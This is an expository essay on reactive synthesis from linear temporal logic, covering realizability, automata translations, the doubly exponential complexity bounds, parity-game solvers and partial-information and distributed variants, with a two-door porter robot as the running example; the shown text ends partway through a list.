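# When working out what an instruction requires is intractable, and what agents should do then

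## What does an instruction mean to an agent that must carry it out?

Reactive synthesis is the branch of computer science that takes a statement of how a system should behave and computes a machine that behaves that way. It deals with systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, lift controllers and robots on duty, which keep responding to inputs they do not control. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, contrast them with programs that read some input, produce an output and stop. Someone who gives an agent a standing instruction is in much the same position as an engineer who specifies such a system, because the instruction has to cover events that nobody can foresee. A central result of almost seventy years of research on this problem is that, for instructions in a standard logic of time, working out whether an agent can obey at all takes doubly exponential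 time in the worst case. An agent may therefore have to act on an instruction before it has finished working out what the instruction requires.

### A porter with two doors

Suppose a porter robot controls two doors. A visitor at door 1 presses a button to send request r1, and a visitor at door 2 sends r2. The robot can open door 1 (g1, for "grant") or door 2 (g2). Its instruction is to answer every request and never to have both doors open at once, perhaps because they form an airlock. Computer scientists call this task the arbiter, and Finkbeiner uses it for two circuits that share a communication bus.

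Time runs in steps. At each step the requests arrive first, and then the robot sets the doors. Everything that the robot does not control, here the visitors, makes up the environment. A trace is one complete record of what both sides do, step by step, and it is infinite because the robot's duty has no end date. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how events unfold over time, the instruction becomes this specification:

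G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2) ∧ G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)

The signs ¬, ∧ and → are the ordinary "not", "and" and "if … then". The capital letters are temporal operators. Two of them, X and U, are basic, and F and G abbreviate longer formulas:

- A basic proposition such as r1 is true at step i if it appears in the record for step i.
- X φ ("next") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k, with k ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.
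- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, so φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, so φ fails at no step from now on.

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at step 0. Here is a short one to try them on:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | r1 | r2 | none | r1 | none |
| Open doors | none | g1 | g2 | g1 | none |

At step 0, X g1 is true because door 1 is open at step 1, and F g2 is true because door 2 is open at step 2. The formula (¬g2) U g1 is also true, because door 2 stays shut until door 1 opens. The demand r1 → F g1 can fail only at steps 0 and 3, when r1 arrives. At step 3 door 1 opens in the same step, which counts because "eventually" includes the present. The robot answers r2 one step after it arrives, and the doors are never open together, so the trace fulfils the specification. It does not fulfil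 G F g1, "door 1 opens infinitely often", because door 1 stays shut after step 3.

The formula captures less than the English instruction does. One opening answers any number of waiting requests, and the robot may open a door that nobody asked for. Finkbeiner first draws a five-state machine that responds to each request, then points out that a much simpler one also satisfies the formula by ignoring the requests and opening the two doors in alternation. The simpler machine would comply even if it kept opening doors in an empty building.

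### Four jobs under one name

"Working out what an instruction means" can refer to four different jobs, and they differ enormously in cost.

One is translating the English sentence into the formula above. This step introduces its own errors, and the swinging doors are a mild example.

Another is checking the formula on a recorded trace. If the trace has a finite beginning and then a part that repeats forever, as the one above does, a program can work through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest, marking the steps at which each is true. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formula times the length of the trace. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, separates this check from model checking, in which a tool examines all of a system's possible behaviours at once. Model checking is harder, but it still needs a system that somebody has already built.

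The remaining two jobs start from the formula alone. Deciding realizability means finding out whether some way of acting would fulfil the specification whatever the environment does. Synthesis means constructing a machine that acts that way. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) makes the usual distinction, treating realizability as a yes-or-no question and synthesis as the task of producing the system when the answer is yes.

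Understanding an instruction, in the ordinary sense, is close to doing the first two jobs. A listener who has done them knows the truth conditions and can tell whether any record of events counts as obedience, but may still have no idea what to do next. Piterman's lectures use the example of Nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from rows and whoever takes the last match wins. A child understands the goal in a minute, but cannot tell from its wording whether the player to move can force a win from a given layout.

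Pnueli's *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) states the general point as "Checking is easier than computing". The relation x = y² specifies a program for square roots. Testing a proposed y takes one multiplication, but finding y requires a method. The same difference arises for the robot in Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, which learns tasks from spoken-style commands such as "push the green button". When a command arrives, the robot may know the action and perform it, not know the action at all, or know the action but not the extra steps needed to perform it in the present situation. The robot then asks for further instruction. This works because the teacher knows the missing steps, whereas someone who gives the porter's kind of instruction may not.

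### What some trace fulfils and no strategy can guarantee

A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace fulfils it. That is a weak test, since it allows the environment to be as helpful as anyone could wish. Suppose the porter's instruction is to open door 1 now exactly when a request for it comes at the next step:

G(g1 ↔ X r1)

Many traces fulfil this rule, such as one where the door is open at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and requests come at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. But the robot cannot guarantee that it will follow the rule. If it opens the door at step 0, the environment can withhold the request at step 1, and if it keeps the door shut, a visitor can press the button at step 1. Either way, the robot breaks the rule and could not have avoided doing so. Pnueli remarks in his slides that realizing a rule of this type "requires clairvoyance".

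The order in time matters. *SemML* (2025), which presents a synthesis tool, gives an example with the reverse order. The robot must open the door at the next step exactly when a request comes now, written G(r1 ↔ X g1). It only has to remember one bit, whether a request came at the previous step.

A strategy is a rule that fixes the robot's next move for every history of events so far, without depending on future events. A specification is realizable if some strategy fulfils it against every possible behaviour of the environment. A counterstrategy is the same kind of rule for the environment, and it defeats every strategy of the robot. For the clairvoyant rule, the counterstrategy is to look at the door and then do the opposite.

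Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, treated specifications as games between system and environment. Their results show that one side always has a winning strategy for a very broad class of specifications, including every LTL formula, although mathematicians have constructed other infinite games in which neither side has one. So whenever a specification in this class is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy that proves it. Knowing the environment's rule in advance would not help the robot, since an environment that always does the opposite of what the door suggests wins even if the robot has read its program.

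Instructions can be unrealizable together even when each one is sensible. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* gives two instructions for a coffee machine. When someone presses start, the machine must brew for the next two cycles and then produce coffee. When someone presses the power button, it must stop brewing immediately and never resume. The machine can usually follow both, but not if someone presses start and then presses the power button one cycle later.

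Small changes of wording can also change whether an instruction is realizable. If the porter must open each door in the same step as the request, the instruction is unrealizable, because two visitors may press at the same moment. If one step of delay is allowed, so that r1 requires g1 ∨ X g1 and r2 requires g2 ∨ X g2, the porter who simply alternates between the doors succeeds again.

### Assumptions and guarantees

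Often an instruction is unrealizable only because it relies on an unstated assumption that the environment will cooperate. Suppose the porter robot must not close a door on a person standing in it. If a visitor stops in the first doorway and never moves, the robot can never answer door 2. Pnueli's slides give the example of an arbiter whose client may keep the shared resource forever. The algorithm reports the specification as unrealizable, and the specification lacks a requirement that the client release the resource. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the environment controls a permission signal. If the signal stays off forever, the arbiter is never allowed to grant anything, so a waiting request goes unanswered.

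The usual fix is to write the specification as an implication, with assumptions about the environment on the left and the agent's guarantees on the right. For the porter, the assumption would be that nobody blocks a doorway forever, and the guarantees would be the three parts of the original formula. But an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so on a trace where a visitor blocks a doorway forever, the robot satisfies the specification whatever it does, even if it opens both doors. An author who wants the ban on opening both doors to hold regardless has to place it outside the implication.

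### Safety and liveness

The porter's instruction combines a safety property ("never both doors"), which requires that something bad never happens, with a liveness property ("every request gets an answer"), which requires that something good eventually happens. Manolios and Trefler credit this distinction to Leslie Lamport in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*.

The exact definitions turn on what a finite record can show. If a trace breaks a safety property, there is a definite step at which it does so, and no later good conduct can undo the breach. With a liveness property, every finite record, however bad, still has some continuation that fulfils the property. A guard watching the porter can sound the alarm at the moment both doors stand open. The same guard can watch door 1 stay shut for a thousand steps after a request without ever being able to say that the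 robot has broken its instruction, since the door may open at step 1,001. (A deadline changes this. "Within three steps" is a safety property, because a missed deadline is an event with a date.)

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the until operator in "Door 2 stays shut until door 1 opens" combines a safety property, that door 2 does not open before door 1 opens, with a liveness property, that door 1 eventually opens.

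Either half of the porter's instruction is trivial to satisfy alone. A robot that keeps both doors shut forever never breaks the safety part, and one that props both open answers every request. Satisfying both halves together takes some planning, but not much.

### From a strategy to a machine

Taken literally, a strategy is an infinite table with one entry for every history that could occur. A robot can't store such a table, but it can run a controller, which is a finite-state machine that carries out a strategy. A controller has a fixed number of internal states, and at each step the current state and the latest input determine the output and the next state. The alternating porter needs two states, "door 1's turn" and "door 2's turn".

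Finkbeiner explains that for specifications in LTL, whichever side wins the game has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, so a finite machine is enough. This isn't obvious, because the history grows without limit and the right move might depend on all of it. The machine may still be very large, and somebody has to find it.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Worst-case complexity measures how the running time on the hardest input of size n grows as n grows; here n is the length of the formula. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. PSPACE restricts memory instead of time, to a polynomial amount, which a program may reuse for exponentially many steps. EXPTIME allows 2 to the power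 p(n) steps for some polynomial p, and 2EXPTIME allows 2 to the power 2 to the power p(n). Each class contains the ones before it. If p(n) = n, the 2EXPTIME bound is about 4.3 billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6, because adding one to n squares the total. Checking a recorded trace is in P. Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. Model checking is also PSPACE-complete. Realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, and it has been proved that no algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time, or even in singly exponential time, on all inputs. That result concerns the hardest formulas of each length, though, and the porter's formula is plainly not one of them.

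### From Church's problem to Pnueli and Rosner

Alonzo Church posed the question before the logic existed, at the 1957 Summer Institute of Symbolic Logic, as Montanari (2017) recounts in *The Synthesis Problem*. Church started with a required relation between an infinite stream of input bits and an infinite stream of output bits, and asked for a circuit that produces the output from the input, or a proof that none exists. Buchi and Landweber (1967) solved the problem using infinite games in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, a report that preceded their 1969 journal paper. Their method determines which player wins and constructs a finite-state strategy for that player. It works for specifications in a logic that can express statements about moments and sets of moments, but its running time grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. Finkbeiner quotes Larry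 Stockmeyer's verdict, in his 1974 thesis, that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

LTL, by contrast, came from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove existing programs correct, especially those, like operating systems, that do not normally halt. The paper singled out two notions, invariance and eventuality. Its examples include mutual exclusion and a system that grants every incoming request, which correspond to the two halves of the porter's instruction.

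In the early 1980s, several researchers tried to derive programs directly from temporal formulas, using satisfiability to test whether a program exists. Pnueli noted in 2006 slides that the resulting programs are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) required a program that fulfils the formula in every environment, including hostile ones, and this requirement led to the doubly exponential complexity. According to Pnueli, the result "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time".

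### What the formula leaves out

All of this assumes that the instruction is already a formula, but people give instructions in ordinary language. A request to open a door leaves unclear whether the door can be just ajar, or open for only a tenth of a second. Huffman and Laird observe that even linguistically simple instructions often leave actions and objects incompletely specified, so the listener has to fill them in from context and knowledge of the domain. When an instruction applies can also depend on context. In one record of a student learning to use a flight simulator, they found that 119 of 508 instructions concerned a hypothetical situation rather than the current one.

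This difficulty differs from intractability and needs a different remedy. No amount of calculation from the words will settle the case of the door that stands ajar, but the person who gave the instruction can usually settle it in a sentence. When a specification is precise but intractable, the answer is already fixed, and that person probably knows it no better than the robot does.

In practice the two are hard to separate. "Answer visitors promptly" is vague, so someone has to choose a reading before any computation can begin. No porter can obey if "promptly" means in the same step, but a machine with two states can if it means by the next step.

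## Why is it so costly to decide whether an instruction can be obeyed?

Once someone has chosen a formula for the instruction, a standard algorithm can decide whether the robot can obey it. The algorithm translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, translates that into a deterministic parity automaton, treats the result as a game between the robot and its environment, and solves the game. Khalimov's 2018 thesis, also called *Reactive Synthesis*, traces this approach to Pnueli and Rosner. Each of the two translations can increase the size exponentially, so the game can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

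### A machine that guesses

An automaton here is a finite-state machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. Traces are infinite, so there is no last step at which to decide. A Büchi automaton instead has some states marked as accepting, and a run of the machine succeeds if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same state and input may allow several next states, so one trace can have many runs. The automaton accepts the trace if at least one run succeeds.

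The formula F G ¬r1 means "requests at door 1 eventually stop for good". A Büchi automaton for it needs two states, "waiting" and "committed", and only "committed" is marked. From "waiting", the automaton may stay put or, at any step without a request, move to "committed". A request in "committed" ends the run. If requests come at steps 0 and 3 and never again, a run that commits at step 1 ends at step 3, but a run that commits at step 4 goes on forever, so the automaton accepts. Computer scientists say that the automaton guesses when the requests have stopped.

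In the general construction, each state is a list of the parts of the formula that have to be true from the current step on. When the machine reads a step, it checks the basic propositions on the list against the record and uses the other parts to make the next list. For example, if the list contains F g1, either door 1 is open now and the obligation is met, or F g1 goes on the next list. The marked states stop a run from postponing an obligation forever. A formula with n parts has 2^n possible lists, so the automaton can have about 2^n states, or about a million for n = 20. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis*, describes this translation as typically exponential.

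### Why the agent cannot use the guesses

Consider an instruction that nobody could disobey: either requests at door 1 keep coming forever, or they eventually stop.

G F r1 ∨ F G ¬r1

Every trace fulfils the instruction "either requests keep coming forever or they eventually stop". The usual automaton for it starts by guessing which half is true, and for a complete trace one of the two guesses is always right. But suppose a robot must guess while events are still unfolding. If it guesses that requests will keep coming, the environment sends none. If it guesses that they will stop, it must at some point commit to "no more from now on", and the environment then sends another. If it never commits, the run never reaches a marked state, so the automaton doesn't accept it. The environment therefore wins a game played on this automaton, even though the robot would have fulfilled the instruction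 by standing still.

The remedy is a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each state and input. Its state depends only on what has happened so far, so neither side has to predict anything.

For automata that read finite words, we can remove the guesses by tracking every state the guessing machine could be in. A machine with m states has 2^m sets of states, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)*, cite 2^m as a sufficient size for the deterministic machine. On infinite traces, these sets don't contain enough information. Suppose a request arrives at every second step. The set for F G ¬r1 contains "committed" after each step without a request, so "committed" appears infinitely often, but each time it belongs to a new run that the next request ends. The deterministic machine has to detect that no single run survives.

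Shmuel Safra found a way to do this in 1988, by keeping a tree of sets instead of one set. The result has about m^m states, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With m = 2^n, this is 2^(n · 2^n), which is doubly exponential. The automaton also needs a different acceptance rule, since no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G ¬r1. Under the parity rule, the automaton emits a number, called a priority, at every step, and accepts if the largest priority it emits infinitely often is even. An automaton with a single state can recognise F G ¬r1 this way, by emitting 1 at each request and 0 otherwise.

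Vardi notes that deciding realizability takes singly rather than doubly exponential time if the instruction is given as a Büchi automaton instead of a formula. Part of the running time therefore comes from how much a short formula can express.

### The porter's game

The porter's instruction, to answer every request and never have both doors open, translates into a small deterministic automaton. The automaton can work by tracking which requests are waiting and which door it is checking. If no request is waiting at that door at the end of a step, the check passes to the other door. The automaton emits 2 when the check passes from door 2 back to door 1, and 1 at all other steps. If both doors open together, it enters a trap state that emits 1 forever. There are four sets of waiting requests and two doors to check, so with the trap it has nine states.

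In the game version, the environment chooses which requests to send in each state, and then the robot chooses which doors to open. The environment has four options in each of the nine states, so there are 9 positions where it moves and 36 where the robot does. The robot wins if the largest number that recurs forever is even, which here means that it completes the round of checks infinitely often and stays out of the trap.

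An algorithm solves such games by working backwards. To find the positions from which the environment can force the robot into the trap, it starts with the trap and keeps adding positions where the environment has a move into the set and positions where all the robot's moves lead into it, until there are none left to add. For the parity rule, it nests searches of this type, one for each priority. In the porter's game, the robot wins from every position outside the trap by opening the door under check. The check then moves on at every step, so the robot alternates between the doors. This is the two-state controller that section one reached by common sense.

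In a parity game, the winning side always has a strategy that depends only on the current position, so a controller needs no memory beyond the automaton's states. The same method works for a robot with a map. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that a game graph, such as a map with the moves open to each side, can be combined with a deterministic parity automaton to give another parity game. Its size is about the number of places on the map times the number of states in the automaton.

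### An instruction that needs a huge controller

The porter never comes near the worst case. A memory task does. At each step a visitor shows the robot a code of n bits, b1 to bn. At some point a supervisor says "end" and a last code appears. The instruction is: at the end, signal if and only if the code now shown was shown before. In LTL, "was shown before" becomes

seen = F (¬end ∧ [(b1 ∧ F(end ∧ b1)) ∨ (¬b1 ∧ F(end ∧ ¬b1))] ∧ … )

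with one square bracket for each bit. Each bracket states that a bit has the same value at the earlier step as at the end. With s for the signal, the whole instruction is

(end comes exactly once) → (F(end ∧ s) ↔ seen)

Lengthening the codes by one bit adds one bracket, so the formula grows in proportion to n.

The robot can obey by remembering which codes have appeared, but not by remembering less. Suppose the controller is in the same state after two histories with different sets of codes, and c is a code that appears in only one of them. If the supervisor then says "end" and c appears, the controller does the same thing after either history, which is wrong for one of them. So it needs a separate state for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets of the 2^n codes.

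| Bits in a code | Possible codes | States the controller needs | Memory that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 bits |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits | 128 kilobytes |

This example shows both translations. A guessing automaton can guess in advance which code will come last and whether it will also appear earlier, then check the guess. This takes roughly 2 · 2^n states, or about 64 for five-bit codes. The robot can't guess, because the environment picks the last code after everything else has happened. An automaton that doesn't guess needs more than four billion states for the same five-bit codes.

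The task looks much easier from the last column of the table. The controller only needs a register with one bit per code. It sets a code's bit when that code appears and looks the bit up at the end. For 20-bit codes, this takes a few lines of program and 128 kilobytes of memory, which any cheap microcontroller board with some added memory can manage. A method that lists the controller's states one by one would never finish, but a programmer who saw the pattern could write the program in minutes. So the number of states is a poor measure of how hard a controller is to describe or run.

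For this instruction, the doubly exponential time is an artefact of writing controllers out as lists of states. For others, even deciding whether the robot can obey takes that long, which needs a separate proof.

### Three easier questions about the same formula

None of the cheaper questions about a formula requires an algorithm to remove the guesses.

| Question | What the algorithm searches for | Difficulty |
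|---|---|---|
| Does this recorded trace fulfil the formula? | nothing; it evaluates the formula | in P |
| Can any trace fulfil it? (satisfiability) | one trace that fulfils it | PSPACE-complete |
| Does every trace of this system fulfil it? (model checking) | one trace of the system that breaks it | PSPACE-complete |
| Can the robot guarantee it? (realizability) | a strategy that covers every move of the environment | 2EXPTIME-complete |

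An algorithm that tests satisfiability chooses the trace, so it can pick one that makes the automaton's guesses correct. In model checking, the algorithm looks for a single violation, so it can also choose both the violating trace and the guesses that expose it. In both cases, it looks for a path through the guessing automaton that returns to a marked state and can repeat forever.

The search doesn't have to write down the whole automaton. With 100 parts in the formula there may be 2^100 states, about 10^30, but each state is just a list of 100 yes-or-no entries. The search only has to store a few of these lists at a time, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, though it may still take exponentially long.

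Vardi describes a strategy as an infinite tree of possible paths, which branches wherever the environment has a choice. The robot's move at a branching point has to be right for everything that may follow. If two futures begin with the same history, the robot has to make the same moves in both until they diverge. The guesses violate this constraint, and enforcing it adds the extra exponential.

Model checking is used far more in practice than synthesis. In his thesis, Khalimov attributes this mainly to the difficulty of writing specifications, especially complete ones, rather than to the difference in complexity. When checking an existing system, by contrast, people can list just the properties that matter to them.

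### Why no cleverer algorithm gets round it

The classical algorithm solves the problem in doubly exponential time. Complexity theorists prove that LTL formulas can encode every problem in 2EXPTIME, which means that no algorithm can be much faster.

The encoding uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. In an alternating Turing machine, two players choose the moves, one trying to make the machine accept its input and the other trying to prevent that. The machine accepts if the first player can force it to. A tape of 2^n cells can hold at least 2^(2^n) different strings of symbols, so deciding who wins means solving a game with at least that many positions. Alternating machines with exponentially long tapes solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

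The robot now plays the side that wants acceptance, and the environment plays the other side. After each move, the robot has to write out the contents of the tape cell by cell, giving every cell an address of n bits. The instruction requires it to reach an accepting state without falsifying the tape. "Without falsifying" is hard to express in a short formula because whether a cell is correct depends on that cell and its two neighbours one move earlier, which is about 2^n steps back in the trace. Counting back that far with "next" operators would take about 2^n of them.

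The same trick works here as in the memory task. The environment may object once, by pressing a button right after the robot writes any cell. The formula then compares that cell with the cell at the same address in the previous copy of the tape, bit by bit, with one bracket per address bit. The robot wins if the two cells fit the machine's rules and has broken its instruction if they don't.

If the machine accepts its input, the robot can make the winning moves, copy the tape correctly and satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. If the machine does not accept, the environment can make the other side's winning moves, and the robot can then reach an accepting state only by writing a false cell, which the environment sees and can object to. So the robot can obey the instruction exactly when the machine accepts. Because the formula's length is polynomial in n, a fast test for realizability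 would give a fast way to solve every problem in 2EXPTIME.

### A bound that rests on no conjecture

This hardness result rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that programs with less time can't. It therefore needs no unproved assumption, whereas many hardness results depend on one, usually that P ≠ NP. The theorem goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, and Fortnow and Gasarch credit a paper by Stearns and F. C. Hennie with the tightest version known for ordinary, deterministic machines.

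The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text up to a time limit, and returns the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the limit therefore gives a different answer from D on its own text, so no such program can solve the problem D solves. D takes only somewhat longer than the limit, so some problem in 2EXPTIME has no singly exponential algorithm. If realizability had one, the encoding above would give one for that problem too, which is a contradiction. More exactly, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for realizability takes more than 2^(2^(n^c)) steps on infinitely many formulas.

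A proof that P = NP would therefore not change the bound. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see it proved. Unlike realizability, satisfiability and model checking could conceivably have polynomial-time algorithms, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. Quantum computers could not decide realizability in polynomial time, because everything they can solve in polynomial time lies within PSPACE (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*), which is strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME.

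The distinction between proved and conjectured bounds became a practical one in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that testing whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable takes time exponential in the number of variables, and researchers had derived many other lower bounds from it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Lower bounds that assumed it lost their support overnight, and the one for realizability, which never assumed it, did not. (Worst-case theory can also be a poor guide in the other direction. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that the new algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method inside today's practical solvers.)

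The bound also applies to a very capable AI system that runs on a computer. A better reasoner can spot the register in the memory task, recognise easy cases and answer many formulas quickly. On infinitely many others, it must take as long as the bound requires, give a wrong answer or give none. The theorem does not show which formulas these are, or whether anyone would want to issue them as instructions.

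It also settles a question that the register leaves open, by showing that some instructions can be obeyed only by controllers too large to describe briefly, even as circuits. Suppose instead that every instruction that can be obeyed had a controller that fits in a circuit of polynomial size. An algorithm could then go through all such circuits, reusing the same memory, and model-check each against the formula. That would put realizability in PSPACE, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

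### What faster game solvers change

The last stage of the classical algorithm is solving the parity game. The winner's strategy needs no memory, so a program can check it quickly. This gives a short proof of the right answer whichever side wins, which is not hard to show (Computational Complexity, *Favorite Theorems*, 2024). Problems with short proofs on both sides often turn out to have polynomial algorithms, but for decades nobody could find one for parity games.

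*Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* (Calude, Jain, Khoussainov and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that comes close to polynomial time. For a game of size N, quasipolynomial time means N raised to a fixed power of log N. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

Van der Heijden (2025) then announced the full result in a preprint, *Attractors Is All You Need*, with an algorithm for parity games that runs in time proportional to n²(n + m), where n is the number of positions and m is the number of possible moves between them. The field did not treat the matter as settled. Almost a year later, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, still gave quasipolynomial time as the known bound for parity games, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stated that no polynomial algorithm was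 known for parity games that include chance moves.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists among them quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games and stochastic games, two relatives of parity games. In mean-payoff games the players compete over a long-run average of numbers instead of the largest recurring number, as in parity games. In stochastic games chance decides some of the moves. Soleymani and Farina independently reached quasipolynomial time for stochastic games with a different method, which repeatedly shrinks a box that is certain to contain the vector of the game's values.

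Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm from November that finds the optimal strategy in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything. Soleymani and Farina set out the known reductions from parity games to these games. The algorithm therefore also solves parity games in polynomial time, so it now matters much less whether van der Heijden's own argument is correct.

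For realizability all this progress helps, but only with the last stage. Take a game with N = 2^(2^n) positions and k = 2^n different priorities, which is the scale that the two translations can produce. As rough stand-ins, let an older method take N^k steps, a quasipolynomial one N^(log₂ k) and a polynomial one N²:

| Rough number of steps | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^k | 10^77 | 10^308 | 10^1233 |
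| N^(log₂ k) | 10^19 | 10^48 | 10^116 |
| N² | 10^10 | 10^19 | 10^39 |

The reductions are enormous, but every row is still doubly exponential in n. A better translation can't avoid this for all formulas. If a translation could always produce a parity game of singly exponential size in singly exponential time, the polynomial solver would solve the problem within EXPTIME, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

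Faster solvers matter most when the instruction is short and the map is large. Combining the porter's nine-state automaton with a building plan of a million locations gives a game with tens of millions of positions, and the game grows only in proportion to the plan. Even then, worst-case bounds aren't enough to choose a solver. Zielonka's recursive algorithm, published in 1998, takes exponential time on the worst games but has remained one of the fastest in practice.

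Knowing that the robot can win may not make a winning strategy much easier to find. For mean-payoff games, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that finding the strategy is still as hard as solving the game from scratch.

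## What makes the problem harder still?

So far, the porter robot sees every request, works alone, looks after exactly two doors and deals only with yes-or-no facts. Real commands often break one of these conditions. Hidden facts add little to the worst-case difficulty. But a second agent with its own view of events, or a count that carries over from one step to the next, can make the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification.

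### Facts that the robot cannot see

A specification may mention any signal, but the agent's strategy may depend only on the signals the agent can read. For example, a robot that can read badges can obey the instruction "admit everyone with a badge and nobody without one". The instruction is unrealizable for a robot that can't read them, because two visitors who look the same to it need different treatment. Kupferman and Vardi's *Synthesis with Incomplete Information* gives a similar case, in which a printer scheduler must never print a buggy paper from one of its users but can't detect bugs.

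An agent can deal with some hidden facts just by waiting. Suppose door 1 takes either one or two steps to shut, and the robot has no sensor on it. One step after the command, the door may still be open, but after two steps it is certainly shut. The robot must not open door 2 until door 1 is shut in every situation it can't rule out. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Tabajara and Vardi, 2020) calls such a set of possible situations a belief state.

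Finkbeiner credits Reif with the classic way of handling this. This method replaces the original game with one whose positions are sets of the old positions. The robot always knows which set it is in, so nothing in the new game is hidden from it, but ten old positions can produce up to 1,023 new ones. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) describes a way to avoid building the whole new game. If the robot can win from some set, it can also win from any smaller set within it, since a smaller set means it knows more. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets.

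The set construction would add a third exponential if it were applied to a game that is already doubly exponential. The worst case for LTL is still 2EXPTIME-complete, because an algorithm can handle the hidden signals earlier. It starts with a nondeterministic automaton that looks for breaches of the instruction, and makes this automaton guess the hidden signals too. Removing the guesses adds one exponential even when no signals are hidden, and the same step removes both kinds of guess.

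Tools don't automatically achieve this bound. Tabajara and Vardi's implementation of belief states could take triply exponential time on instructions in LTLf, which is LTL read over finite traces. Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, bring this back down to doubly exponential time by writing each belief state as a single formula that joins with "and" everything the agent may still have to fulfil. Their tool builds a belief state only when the search reaches it, and it far outperforms the earlier tools. They also show that missing information can increase the number of steps a controller needs. They give a small formula that a controller can fulfil in one step if it sees both inputs, but only in two if it sees just one.

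### What must remain possible

LTL describes one trace at a time, so it can't express "it must always remain possible to leave through door 1". The logics CTL and CTL* describe the whole tree of possible futures. They add A ("in every future") and E ("in some future"), so the instruction can be written as AG EF g1. In CTL, an A or E must come directly before each temporal operator, while CTL* allows any combination.

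Realizability is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL* when the robot can see everything. Kupferman and Vardi proved that both bounds stay the same when some information is hidden. The robot must then make the same move on any two branches that look the same to it, and an ordinary tree automaton can't check this. Kupferman and Vardi therefore used alternating automata, which can send several copies of themselves down the same visible branch, one for each value of the hidden signals.

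The bounds do rise if the environment can withdraw some of its options. For example, whether a visitor can leave may depend on whether a building manager has switched off the exit button. Finkbeiner and Schewe show in *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis* that CTL then becomes 2EXPTIME-complete and CTL* 3EXPTIME-complete, one exponential more in each case. LTL is unaffected because its requirements apply to every trace, so they are hardest to meet when the environment keeps all its options.

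### Two porters who cannot compare notes

Suppose instead that each door has its own robot, which sees only that door's button. The instruction is still to answer every request and never have both doors open. The two robots can obey it if they share a clock, with one opening its door on odd steps and the other on even steps. But Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every instruction, whether two such agents can be designed to obey it.

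Their proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. Pnueli and Rosner turn any such machine into an instruction that two porters can obey exactly if the machine halts. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, restate the construction. The environment sends each porter start signals, and a porter answers each signal by writing out a configuration of the machine, which consists of its tape, its internal state and the position of its head. The environment may send a signal only when neither porter is writing, and neither porter may ever be more than one signal ahead. The instruction has three rules:

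- At its first signal, a porter writes the machine's initial configuration.
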